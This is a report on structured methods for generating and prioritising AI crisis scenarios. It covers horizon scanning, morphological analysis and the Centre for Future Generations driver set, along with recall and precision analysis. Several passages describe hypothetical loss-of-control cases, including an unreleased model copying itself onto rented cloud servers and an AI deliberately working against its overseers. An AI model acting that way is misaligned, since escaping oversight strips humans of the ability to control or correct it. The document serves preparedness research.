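# Structured Methods for Listing and Ranking Large Numbers of AI Crisis Scenarios

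## AI crisis scenarios and the tests of a method for listing them

An AI crisis is an event in which artificial intelligence causes or threatens severe harm and people have to decide quickly how to respond. A scenario describes one way such a crisis could unfold. Governments, AI companies and research institutes write scenarios to find out in advance who would notice the crisis, who would be in charge and which powers they would need but lack.

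There are too many possible AI crisis scenarios to study each one. Ten factors with two possible values each give 1,024 situations, and a ministry can study perhaps a few dozen carefully. Planners in defence, business and engineering met this problem long before AI, and AI planners now use four of their methods for producing large sets of scenarios and cutting them down: horizon scanning, morphological analysis, cross-impact matrices and red-team wargaming. Whether a method works depends on what the planner wants from it, which may be a list that leaves little out, better predictions, or different decisions.

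### What counts as an AI crisis

Published definitions are mostly based on harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, distinguish four levels: a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm; an incident, which does lead to harm; a serious incident, which involves a death or something of similar weight; and a disaster, which disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope with its own resources. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, set a rough threshold for an AI catastrophe, the most severe level, of at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They consider this consistent with China's most severe tier of natural disaster and with California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers.

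Whether an event is a crisis depends partly on how quickly people must act, not only on how much harm it does. A near miss, which Perset and Aranda class as a hazard, is a crisis for the people who have one night to stop it, while a slow harm can be enormous without ever requiring such an urgent response. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) stress that crises leave less time for decisions.

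People disagree more about what "loss of control" means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large expert review, reserves the term for severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Such a case requires a system capable of undermining oversight, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the system the access to do harm. The review separates this active form from a passive one, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines the term more widely, as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. The study also found no clear threshold at which such an incident should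 trigger an emergency response.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares competing definitions of loss of control and finds that they differ on how capable the system must be and whether people can ever regain control. In response, it plots 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt) and uses the plot to define three degrees: deviation, which is easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which is very hard to contain but possible; and strict loss of control, which ends in human extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as relative, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it, and a group can lose control to systems far less capable than a superintelligence.

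The broad definition, under which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system, seems more useful for planning because it includes recoverable cases, where a prepared response can help most. But a list that is nearly complete under the strict definition may omit most of the cases the broad one covers.

Three short examples show how different the items on such a list can be.

- *Misuse.* A small group uses AI to engineer a pathogen and releases it, and hospitals in several countries fill up. Wilkinson and colleagues give this as one form that malicious use could take.
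- *Loss of control.* An unreleased model copies itself out of its developer's servers onto rented cloud computers. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use this case to ask who would detect it, which agency would own it, and what legal power could make the cloud provider switch the machines off.
- *Cascading failure.* The major AI providers go down at the same moment, and the banks, hospitals and food distributors that depend on them stop working. Nobody intended it and no system resists repair.

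These categories overlap. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) describes interacting AI systems that compete for resources so fast that they drain a power grid or a financial market before people can step in. This resembles a cascade, but he classifies it as accidental loss of control because of the response it needs. An accident of this kind stops once something breaks the link between the systems, so it calls for automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock exchanges. He argues that an AI system working against its overseers calls for authorised, step-by-step escalation instead, because it will adapt to whatever they do.

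### Scenarios, forecasts and ranked lists

A forecast states how likely something is. It can be checked only if it answers a resolvable question, which has observable criteria and a deadline, such as "Will a developer confirm before 1 January 2028 that one of its models copied itself to outside servers without permission?" The claim "An AI will escape" is too vague to qualify. A scenario can include a probability but need not, and many people who write scenarios would refuse to give one. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, Thomas Scherer's review of more than 100 books and articles for the foreign-policy think tank fp21, uses this distinction throughout, treating forecasting as the study of what will happen and foresight as the study of what may happen.

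Adding detail to a scenario makes it more useful to a planner but less likely to come true as written. Suppose a scenario specifies ten independent details, each of them 80% likely. The chance that all ten hold is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Anyone who judges scenarios by whether they came true will reject nearly all of them, including some very useful ones.

Enumeration and prioritization are also separate tasks. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) follows professional risk management standards, which distinguish identifying risks, analysing their causes and likelihood, and evaluating whether they warrant action. Enumeration is the first step, and prioritization draws on the other two to rank risks by importance. In practice, each task affects the other. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment, as Mengesha and colleagues describe it, leaves out emerging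 risks that lie more than two years ahead or that its assessors rate below a 1-in-100,000 yearly likelihood. This ranking rule removes risks before anyone has examined them. Enumeration also affects prioritization, because choosing how many scenarios of each kind to include weights them even when planners assign no explicit weights. Twelve of the 15 national planning scenarios used by FEMA, the US disaster agency, concerned terrorism, and the list of capabilities that officials derived from them was skewed towards terrorism as a result.

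A long list of scenarios is useful mainly because a plan built for one scenario can fail in another. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations it prompted did not allow for transmission by people without symptoms, which turned out to be the defining feature of Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues found some evidence of the same problem in their AI pilot, where scenarios within one class of threat differed in the responses they needed about as much as scenarios from different classes did. If the pattern holds, one loss-of-control scenario cannot represent the rest. The evidence is weak, since the team had rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice.

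That shortfall is also the best argument against long lists. Comparing all 65 capabilities with the team's 28 scenarios takes one rater 1,820 judgments, and the team ran out of time long before it had worked through the scenarios. A list isn't useful if nobody has time to work through it, so every method for generating scenarios also needs a way to discard some.

### The four methods

**Horizon scanning** is a systematic search for early signs of threats and opportunities that are still little known. It grew out of business planning. In 1967 Francis Aguilar published a study of how managers scan their surroundings, and in 1975 the strategist Igor Ansoff introduced the idea of the "weak signal" to the field. A scan produces a list of signals, which someone must then turn into scenarios.

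**Morphological analysis** starts with a set of drivers, which are factors that shape the future, and the states each driver can take. It lists every combination of those states, then removes the combinations that contain incompatible pairs. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed the method at Caltech in the 1940s and applied it to subjects such as jet engines. It produces many combinations, each only a bare outline of a scenario.

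Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised **cross-impact analysis** in 1966 because expert surveys treated each future event as independent of the others. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published the variant most relevant to scenario sets in 2006. In this variant, experts use a matrix to record how each driver's state promotes or hinders the states of the others. A calculation then identifies the small subset of combinations that are internally consistent.

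**Red-team wargaming** combines two military practices. Prussian officers trained on a map game, the *Kriegsspiel*, from the 1820s, and during the Cold War American planners called the people who played the Soviet side the "red team". In a wargame, players' moves change what happens next, whereas a tabletop exercise is a guided discussion of a crisis, often with events the organisers fixed beforehand. Both methods produce a few scenarios, each played out in full. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* draws on three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials, that all used the same invented cyber crisis.

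None of the four methods ranks scenarios by importance. A cross-impact matrix comes closest, but it selects scenarios for internal consistency, and a perfectly consistent scenario may be trivial.

### Three tests, and how a method can pass one and fail another

*Coverage* is the share of important crises that a scenario set includes. *Forecasting value* is how much a method improves the accuracy of predictions over unaided judgment. *Decision influence* is a change in plans, budgets or rules traceable to the method's output, whether or not the change was wise.

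Suppose a ministry commissions three pieces of work, and ten serious AI crises follow over the next five years. The first team lists 200 scenarios, which include nine of the ten crises, so its coverage is excellent. However, it gives every scenario a probability of 5%, as do officials who have never heard of the method. That is close to the actual rate of 4.5% (9 in 200), but it doesn't distinguish the nine scenarios that happen from the 191 that don't, so the forecasts have no value. The list doesn't change any budgets either. The second team answers only four questions, far more accurately than the officials do, but nobody reads its memo. The third team runs a single wargame about a failing power-grid controller, a crisis that never happens. During the game, however, the minister learns that nobody has the legal power to order a data centre to shut down, and a new law follows within the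 year.

According to fp21, researchers who followed up on a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community found virtually no evidence that even its most accurate forecasts reached intelligence products, let alone policymakers.

Two further measures for checking a list against events are *precision*, the share of flagged items that came to matter, and *recall*, the share of items that mattered that the list had flagged. The 200-scenario list has a recall of 90% and a precision of 4.5%. A more cautious team that listed five scenarios, three of which happened, would have a precision of 60% and a recall of 30%. Adding items never lowers recall, but it usually lowers precision. Most planners will accept lower precision for crises, because missing a catastrophe does more harm than including a scenario that never happens, but only while the list is short enough that someone will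 read it all.

Recall is the closest observable measure to coverage, but it counts only the crises that occurred, while coverage concerns all the crises that matter, including those that luck or good policy prevented. Recall is also imprecise when there are few crises. If a list includes nine of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%, even if the ten are treated as independent draws. Precision counts a scenario as a false alarm if it prompted a precaution that prevented the crisis.

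A forecasting model for political instability illustrates these measures. The Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA set up in 1994, ranked countries by risk each year and flagged the top fifth. According to fp21, the model flagged 86% of the cases of instability between 1995 and 2004 and correctly left 81% of the stable cases unflagged. If 20 in every 1,000 country-years brought instability, the model would correctly flag about 17 of them and raise about 186 false alarms, a precision of roughly 8%. When researchers applied the model to the following decade, recall fell from 86% to 35%.

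Overall accuracy, the figure people quote most readily, can hide all of this. In a Pentagon-funded project that fp21 also describes, a rule that predicted "same as last year" was right more than 90% of the time for rare events such as rebellions, even though it could never predict a change.

Someone also has to judge whether a real event matches a listed scenario. The UK's register included a pandemic, so on a loose reading it anticipated Covid-19, but it missed the feature that decided whether the plans would work. Any recall figure for a scenario list depends on hundreds of small judgments like this.

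### The evidence and its weak points

Evidence on coverage comes from follow-up studies and formal calculation. A follow-up study checks an old list against what happened. This is the most direct evidence available, but it arrives years late, and the people who match scenarios to events already know the outcome. Calculation is quicker and can establish exactly how many combinations a set of drivers allows and which of them are self-contradictory, but it cannot reveal a driver that nobody wrote down. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own library, where the choice of threat classes and axes limits which scenarios anyone can find.

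Controlled experiments give the strongest evidence of whether a technique improves forecasts, because they compare people who used it with similar people who did not. But they need many questions that resolve within months, and AI catastrophes have so far been neither frequent nor quick to resolve, so applying the results to AI crises requires a large extrapolation. Expert surveys can cover the catastrophes directly, but they record beliefs, and a panel can agree closely and be wrong. This is also true of Delphi surveys, in which anonymous experts see one another's answers and may revise their own.

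Influence on decisions is the hardest of the three to establish. Observers of an exercise may see officials discover a gap in their powers, but with only a few sessions and no comparison group, they cannot tell whether an ordinary meeting would also have exposed it. Exercises may also persuade for the wrong reason. In scenario workshops on infrastructure cited by fp21, participants changed their minds about an investment depending on how useful it was in the scenario they happened to receive. Case histories follow events further, from a report to a budget line or a law, but they cannot show what would have happened without the report. They are also a skewed sample, because fp21 found that advocates of scenario work had written most of them and that some researchers in the field also work as foresight consultants.

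## Horizon scanning: follow-up studies of what scans caught

Conservation scientists have run a horizon scan every year since 2009 using nearly the same procedure, and several national health agencies scan for new drugs and devices. Both keep dated lists of what they flagged, so researchers can check years later what became of each item. A few have done this, mostly for their own scans.

### From a long list to a short one

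The first step in a scan is to define its subject, its time horizon and who will use the result, which can take a trial run. *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) describes a US Forest Service team that started with "natural resources and the environment", found the subject too broad and narrowed it to forests. The conservation scans look for issues that few conservationists know about and that could affect biodiversity within roughly the next decade.

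Sutherland, Dias and colleagues describe the remaining steps in *A horizon scan of emerging global biological conservation issues for 2020*. Their 23 panellists gathered signals from journals, seminars, social media and overheard conversations, and consulted about 830 other people. Merging near-duplicates left a long list of 89 topics. Each panellist then privately scored every topic from 0 to 1,000 for its potential effect on conservation, and noted which they had already heard of. Because attention flags towards the end of a long list, the organisers handed it out in three orders. They also converted each person's scores into ranks, so a panellist who gave everything 900 could not outweigh one who rarely went above 300.

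The top 38 topics, including four tied for 35th place, went through to a second round. Two panellists investigated each topic. Neither had proposed it, and usually neither was an expert on it. Wintle and colleagues explain that non-experts may bring fewer preconceptions, and that the experts will speak up in the discussion anyway. At a meeting in Cambridge, the panel discussed the topics one by one and privately rescored each right after discussing it. The 15 topics with the best median ranks became the published list.

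This procedure is a variant of the Delphi survey, with a face-to-face argument between the two anonymous rounds. It protects junior panellists from senior ones fairly well. But several of its rules determine what kind of threat can reach the final list, and they would do the same if a planner used the method for AI.

The most important rule in a horizon scan is that topics must be novel. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues started with 96 submissions for *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* and excluded six about shifts in government funding because the cuts were already happening and widely known, not because they were unimportant. The organisers also set aside three topics that more than 55% of the panel had heard of, although the panel argued successfully for restoring one. Under the same rule, a scan for AI crises would probably exclude AI-assisted bioweapons, since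 most specialists have heard of the danger. A ministry still has to plan for it, so this type of scan can add to a scenario list but can't supply all of it.

*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* reports that broad issues, such as "regulation of bioengineering", also typically outscore specific ones because they contain many smaller issues. An AI panel might well rank "loss of control" above "a model copies itself onto rented servers", though the second is much more useful to a planner.

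Ranking topics by their median can also exclude one that a minority of panellists consider most important. Suppose ten of 26 panellists rank a topic first out of 35, and the other 16 rank it thirtieth. Its median rank is 30, so it drops out. This is sensible for most purposes because it stops a faction from controlling the list. But it is a weakness for rare catastrophes, because a minority of specialists may be the only people who understand the threat.

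### Automated and AI-assisted scanning

Software can take over the gathering and part of the sorting. The International Biosecurity Intelligence System, which watches for animal and plant diseases, collects news reports, blog posts and research papers that match certain keywords. Registered users promote items that look important and demote junk, and the demoted items help train the filtering software. The system once picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an affected farm in France. Further reports showed that businesses the disease had shut down were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

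Automated searches are fast and cover far more text than a panel can read, but they depend on keywords, which are hard to choose without some idea of what to look for. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* relied on experts partly because people can spot an issue before it has an established name. Some text-mining researchers try to get round this problem by looking for changes in how scientists write, such as excited language about an idea or a spate of new acronyms, which may mean that a field has begun to accept the idea.

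Searches also miss material that isn't publicly available. Wintle and colleagues mention paywalled, internal and commercially sensitive material. This would limit an AI scan more than most, because the earliest sign of a dangerous capability may be a test result that only the developer has seen.

Generative AI has also been used in the expert scans, in one case without the organizers asking for it. While preparing the 2026 workshop, Sutherland and colleagues discovered that someone had used generative AI to prepare two of the submitted issues. The panel gave both extra scrutiny, and neither finished in the top 15. This is weak evidence about the quality of AI-prepared issues, because two topics drawn at random from the 35 under discussion would both miss the top 15 about a third of the time, and the extra scrutiny may have counted against the two AI-prepared issues. A fair test would mix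 many AI-written and human-written submissions and hide their origin from the panel.

### What became of the flagged issues

In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) revisited the first conservation scan, from 2009. They reviewed the literature on each of its 15 topics, counted the scientific and news articles that mentioned it before and after the scan, and had a panel score how its importance had changed. Five topics had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to collect environmental data. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

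The scan's precision was 33% if only widespread effects count and 73% if moderate effects count too. With only 15 topics, both figures are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower one runs from about 12% to 62%. A looser threshold can also make a scan look more successful. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), a post on The Applied Ecologist's Blog, reported that almost all the 2009 issues had since "increased in importance", which is a much easier test to pass. William Sutherland led both the original scan and the review, so an outside assessor would be welcome.

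The panel certainly identified issues before they were widely known in the field. In a 2010 survey of 12 conservation organisations, 77% of respondents had not heard of microplastics as an issue and 54% had not heard of synthetic meat. The review followed only the 15 topics the panel selected, so it is harder to judge whether the panel chose well. If a third of the discarded topics also went on to have widespread effects, the scoring and discussion did not improve the selection.

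Health agencies scan for a narrower purpose, which is to learn of new technologies in time to assess them before hospitals start buying. Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, evaluated Spain's programme for non-drug technologies, which identified 338 technologies between 2016 and 2023. Most came from the biomedical press, the PubMed database and industry. In a preliminary analysis of these sources, 31% of the technologies later received a full assessment, in every case three years after the programme had identified them.

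That 31% is a rough guide to precision. It is too low because technologies that the scanners found in 2023 had not had time to complete a three-year wait for assessment. It may also be too high, because officials can fully assess a technology that doesn't matter to patients, and the scan itself may have put the technology on their agenda. The same records could be used to calculate recall, the share of all full assessments in Spain that the scan had anticipated, but Puñal-Riobóo and colleagues report only the share of detected technologies that were later assessed.

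Singapore's programme scans much more widely. Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025) report in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* that the programme identified 1,703 medical technologies from 2020 to 2023 and completed in-depth assessments of 20, slightly more than 1%. They found that 14 of the 20 belonged to fields on a list of the top ten health technology trends that Canada's health technology agency had published in 2022.

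This comparison measures agreement between two agencies, which is weaker evidence than agreement with events because both agencies could have missed the same thing. The fields are also so broad that a match is easy to get (AI for diagnostics accounts for five of the 14 technologies). Even so, the 14 technologies fall into only five fields, which suggests that about half of the Canadian trends had no counterpart among the technologies that Singapore assessed in depth.

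### Counting what the scans missed

None of these three evaluations counted the important developments that the scanners missed, so they provide almost no evidence about recall. Wintle and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for research on missed issues.

An older British study, *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004), came closer. It evaluated the UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre like a medical test, comparing its predictions about which health technologies would have a large impact with what experts thought three to five years later. The centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that turned out to matter (its recall, or sensitivity in medicine) and passed over 73% of those that did not. Its precision was 14%, so about six in every seven flags were false alarms.

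The published percentages and confidence intervals fit a sample of about 118 technologies, seven of which proved important. The centre would have flagged five of the seven, plus about 30 others. The recall figure is fragile, since one more miss would have cut it from 71% to 57%, and its confidence interval runs from 36% to 92%. The study also found that 98% of the unflagged technologies turned out not to matter. That is only slightly better than the result of flagging nothing, because about 94% of all the technologies did not matter.

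Even this study probably overstates recall. Simpson and colleagues tested only predictions the centre had made, so technologies it never noticed could not count as misses. The 71% therefore measures only how well the centre sorted the technologies it found.

Measuring how much a scan finds also requires an independent list of everything that happened, which drug regulators have. The International Horizon Scanning Initiative, which nine European countries fund jointly, now has a proposed measure of database coverage that is equivalent to recall. It is the share of drugs and uses newly approved by the European Medicines Agency that were in the initiative's database. Yet when 18 members of the initiative's executive committee ranked nine possible performance measures, they put the accuracy of "disruptive" flags first. Checking whether the drugs the initiative had passed over were in fact harmless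 to health systems and budgets, which would expose misses, came last.

AI planners have no equivalent of the regulator's list. The incidents that companies and journalists choose to publicise are a partial sample, and nobody can compile a list of crises that have not happened yet. Two partial substitutes seem feasible.

The first is to keep a record of the rejected topics. The 2026 conservation panel scored 88 topics and left more than 70 of them off its final list. If assessors reviewed all 88 in 2036, without knowing which had made the list, they could see how many important topics the panel had considered and rejected.

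The other substitute adapts the way ecologists count fish, which is to catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose two panels scan for AI crises separately. One lists 40 scenarios and the other 30, with 20 in common. The first panel has found 20 of the second panel's 30, which suggests a recall of about 67% and a total of about 60 scenarios. Since the two lists together contain 50, both panels have missed roughly ten. The calculation assumes that the panels work independently, but in practice they would read the same papers and know the same people, which increases the overlap and inflates the estimated recall. Still, a low overlap would clearly show that neither list is close to complete, and the planners would know this within weeks.

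### When a warning changes the outcome

A threat may fade *because* the scan drew attention to it, and all the precision figures would count that success as a false alarm. Simpson and colleagues raise this objection to their own results, since early warning systems exist partly to control how fast hospitals adopt new technologies.

For example, the conservation scan for 2016 warned that melting sea ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents such fishing for at least 16 years. The warning was wrong if judged by damage done, but the danger may well have been real. Whether the scan contributed to the agreement is a separate question, and Sutherland and colleagues write in the 2026 scan that it is not possible to determine whether flagging an issue affected its development.

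They are surely correct about any single issue, but it should be possible to learn something from many issues. The panels rank their topics and publish only the top 15. A panel considers the 16th topic nearly as promising as the 15th, but the scan does not publicise it. Comparing what happened to topics just above and just below the cutoff would isolate much of the effect of publication. If warnings lead to prevention, the published threats should do less damage than the unpublished ones ranked just below them.

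The study would have to measure damage separately from publicity, because publication could easily increase the number of articles about a topic while reducing the harm. It would also reliably detect only large differences. Taking three topics on each side of the line in all 17 scans gives 51 in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 28 percentage points but not one much smaller. Topics from the recent scans would need years before their outcomes could be judged. Assessors could also record, for every threat that faded, whether anyone had acted against it first and whether they had cited the scan.

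A follow-up study is only possible if scanners write down what they did, and many do not. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, drew up a 35-item checklist for scans of health technology and tried it on 17 reports from their own institute, the UK's national horizon scanning centre. Every report explained why the scan was needed and what it would include. But the item on how scanners selected their signals scored only 46%, and the item on the full search strategy scored 38%. None of the reports had a protocol registered in advance, and none assessed how certain its findings were. Without a protocol, readers cannot tell whether the scanners changed their criteria after seeing the results.

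The checklist also covers disclosure of any AI tool used for searching. It is still a prototype; its designers have tested it only in-house and plan to present it to outside experts. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, which draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, also identifies a need for robust standards, so the need extends well beyond medicine.

### Catalogues of AI risk as scans of the literature

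The conservation method has spread to research on existential risks, and Wintle and colleagues note that a Cambridge centre in that field has produced scans since 2017. AI appeared even earlier in the conservation scans, where the 2016 list included "artificial superintelligence". Ten years later, Sutherland and colleagues report that this issue has developed rapidly, but their evidence concerns software that identifies species, processes images and sound, and draws maps. AI has advanced a great deal since 2016, but these tools are not superintelligence, so whether the item counts as a hit depends on how loosely one reads it.

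Much of the systematic listing of AI risks draws on published documents instead of expert panels. The AI Risk Repository, a database that MIT researchers maintain, collects about 1,700 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorts them into 24 groups, which experts have since ranked. Each framework contributes about 23 entries on average, and frameworks that cover the same topics will often list the same danger in different words, so the total overstates the number of distinct risks.

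*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) describes its selection process in enough detail to show what a literature scan can lose. The team searched three academic databases for English-language work on large-scale harms from AI and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts and kept 112, and a closer reading reduced these to 86. The team drew 13 categories of risk from those 86 documents, such as loss of control, damage to democracy and the concentration of power, along with 50 sources of risk.

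Before the full search, the team compared two sets of search terms on a sample of results. They chose the set that found more relevant articles (143 against 64) and had a higher share of relevant results (about 25% against 13%). This was a sensible choice, but the comparison mostly tested precision and could not reveal relevant papers that both sets missed. Both sets required words for large-scale harm, such as "catastrophic" together with "risk", so they could have missed an engineer's paper describing, in purely technical language, a new way for AI agents to fail. The team also excluded blogs, websites and newspapers, where a first report of trouble may well appear.

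Even a thorough literature scan can add a danger to the taxonomy only after someone has noticed it, written it up and indexed it. For the MIT repository, someone must also have put the danger into a framework. Conservation panellists, by contrast, can submit something they overheard last week. The delay in literature scans is a problem for a technology that changes within months. The taxonomy's designers ran their trial searches in May 2024, and they warn that rapid development may bring risks that their sources do not cover.

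Catalogues seem better suited to checking a scenario list than to producing one. A planner can sort existing scenarios into the 13 categories or the 24 groups and look for empty ones. For example, the taxonomy has a category for harms to non-humans, including the creation of AI systems capable of suffering, which few defence ministries would have thought of. The planner can then decide whether to add scenarios to an empty category or deliberately leave it empty.

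A category that already contains a scenario can still have gaps. The taxonomy puts misalignment, loss of control and rogue AI in a single category called "control". Gruetzemacher's runaway interactions between AI systems would belong there, and so would an AI that deliberately works against its overseers, although he recommends a different response to each. If the catalogue included only one of these scenarios, the category would look covered while the other scenario had no plan. Wintle and colleagues distinguish two kinds of scanning that could divide the remaining work. Exploratory scanning looks for dangers missing from the catalogue, while issue-centred scanning uses warning indicators to track whether known dangers are growing.

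Both catalogues also list risks one at a time, but a crisis may involve several at once. The taxonomy's designers note that connected risks could amplify one another. The taxonomy's 13 categories form 78 possible pairs, without counting differences in severity or in who is responsible. Planners who want to examine these combinations have to construct them.

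## Morphological analysis: counting and filtering combinations

If each of the taxonomy's 13 risk categories is either present or absent in a crisis, there are 2^13, or 8,192, possible combinations. Morphological analysis lists them all and discards those that contain an incompatible pair, so planners do not have to read each one.

### Multiplying drivers and judging pairs

Tom Ritchey, a Swedish analyst, adapted Zwicky's method for computers, and several AI studies follow his version. Once a team has chosen its drivers, it gives each one a short list of states, which should exclude one another and together cover every possibility, so that any future matches exactly one of them. The number of combinations, N, is the product of the numbers of states:

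N = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Here n is the number of drivers, and s₁ is the number of states that driver 1 can take. If every driver has k states, N = kⁿ.

The team then takes two drivers at a time and asks, for each pair of their states, whether both could hold in the same world. Ritchey calls this step cross-consistency assessment. To find the number of judgments, P, multiply the numbers of states for every pair of drivers and add up the results:

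P = s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + … + sₙ₋₁sₙ

If every driver has k states, P = k² × n(n − 1)/2.

Ten drivers with five states each make 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. But the drivers form only 45 pairs, each with 25 pairs of states, so the team has to judge 1,125 pairs of states. At a minute each, that would take one person about 19 hours. Reading every combination at the same pace would take more than 18 years without a break.

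The shortcut works because each judgment covers many combinations. In the ten-driver example, a single "no" removes 390,625 of them, or 4% of the total, and nobody will look at them again, even if the judgment was careless.

Some pairs are incompatible by definition. If one company has the only advanced AI model in the world, it can't also have ten equal competitors. Other pairs only seem incompatible based on experience. For example, a team might decide that no arms race would start unless AI was speeding up research. Such judgments are forecasts, so they can be wrong.

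Teams can also grade how consistent each pair is. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which imagines future human technology to work out what traces distant astronomers might detect, scored each pair from 0 (not consistent) to 3 (highly consistent). The language model Claude supplied arguments about the pairs, and people made the decisions. This seems a sensible way to divide the work, since few people would want to write a thousand justifications, and written arguments make it easier to revisit a judgment later. However, a tired reviewer might agree with whatever the model has written.

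### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has published enough about its AI scenarios for an outsider to check the filtering. Between August 2024 and April 2025 its team identified 25 candidate drivers, each of which could change a major decision, such as where to invest billions or what an international agreement should contain. It then kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. It dropped "upstream" factors, such as a Chinese move against Taiwan, because they mainly act through other drivers, and "downstream" ones, such as job losses, because they mostly follow from the rest.

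Each of the nine drivers is a yes-or-no question. Four concern what AI can do and how safe it is:

- whether AI agents can reliably do multi-step office work;
- whether they can speed up AI research and development (R&D) at least threefold;
- whether guardrails prevent large-scale misuse;
- whether there is "scalable alignment", a method that keeps AI systems faithful to their developers' goals even when people can no longer check the work.

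The other five concern who has AI and how governments behave:

- whether the US has only a narrow lead over China;
- whether one developer is a clear front-runner;
- whether anyone can download a powerful "open-weight" model;
- whether US-China rivalry has escalated into a state-backed race;
- whether a binding multilateral safety agreement exists.

Nine yes-or-no drivers make 512 (2⁹) combinations, and checking them fully takes 144 pair judgments. CFG published four exclusions. It ruled out worlds with neither automated R&D nor scalable alignment, worlds with an escalated rivalry but no automated R&D, and worlds that combine a clear front-runner, a narrow US lead, and no multilateral agreement. The fourth exclusion, as printed, covers worlds with both powerful open-weight models and inadequate guardrails.

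No driver appears in more than one of the following groups, so the number of surviving combinations is the product of the last column.

| Drivers | Combinations | Excluded | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated R&D, scalable alignment, escalated rivalry | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, multilateral agreement | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Open-weight models, guardrails | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Useful agents | 2 | 0 | 2 |

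The five combinations in the top row come from two cases. If AI has automated R&D, neither exclusion applies, and alignment and rivalry can take any of their four combinations. If it has not, alignment must be solved and the rivalry must not have escalated, which leaves one combination. Applied strictly, the exclusions leave 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations.

The filter also changed the balance of the set. Automated R&D occurs in half of the original 512 combinations but in 168 of the surviving 210, or 80%. In the other 42, someone has always solved scalable alignment, which is an odd assumption for a world of slow progress. CFG excluded the slow-progress combinations with unsolved alignment because alignment matters less when AI is less capable. That is a good reason to merge the solved and unsolved versions of a slow world, but not to drop the unsolved one.

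Two of the exclusions have definition problems. In one case, CFG explains that it left out open-weight models *without* large-scale misuse, because misuse is more relevant to policy. But the pairing it printed combines open-weight models with guardrails that *fail*, which is the misuse case it wanted to keep. That pairing would rule out "Decentralised Mayhem", which *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) includes among CFG's final scenarios. In that story, a research collective breaks the guardrails on an open-weight model, and hackers use it to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. The pairing is probably a misprint. Correcting it would change which combinations remain, but there would still be 210.

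CFG also defines a "narrow US lead" in two ways. In its list of drivers, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its leading Chinese rival, but in its explanation of the exclusion, the US is at least a year ahead. Only the first definition conflicts with a clear American front-runner, because an American company that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China. Under the second definition, a clear American front-runner would guarantee a narrow US lead, so the exclusion would remove one of the most ordinary futures on the list. Even under the first definition, there is no conflict if the front-runner is Chinese.

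CFG acknowledges that some of the combinations it excluded are possible. Its exclusions about rivalry and the front-runner are based on plausibility and would alone leave 336 combinations. Its exclusions about alignment and open-weight models are based on relevance to policy and remove another 126. CFG says that open-weight models without mass misuse, for example, are not unlikely. Excluding such combinations is a reasonable way to keep the set small, but a planner would be wrong to treat the remaining ones as the only possible futures.

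The four exclusions also don't remove a pairing that most readers would question, in which AI agents can triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably do routine office tasks. Excluding it would remove 84 of the 210 combinations, leaving 126. The pairing looks at least as doubtful as an arms race without automated R&D, though it isn't quite impossible, since AI progress has often been uneven.

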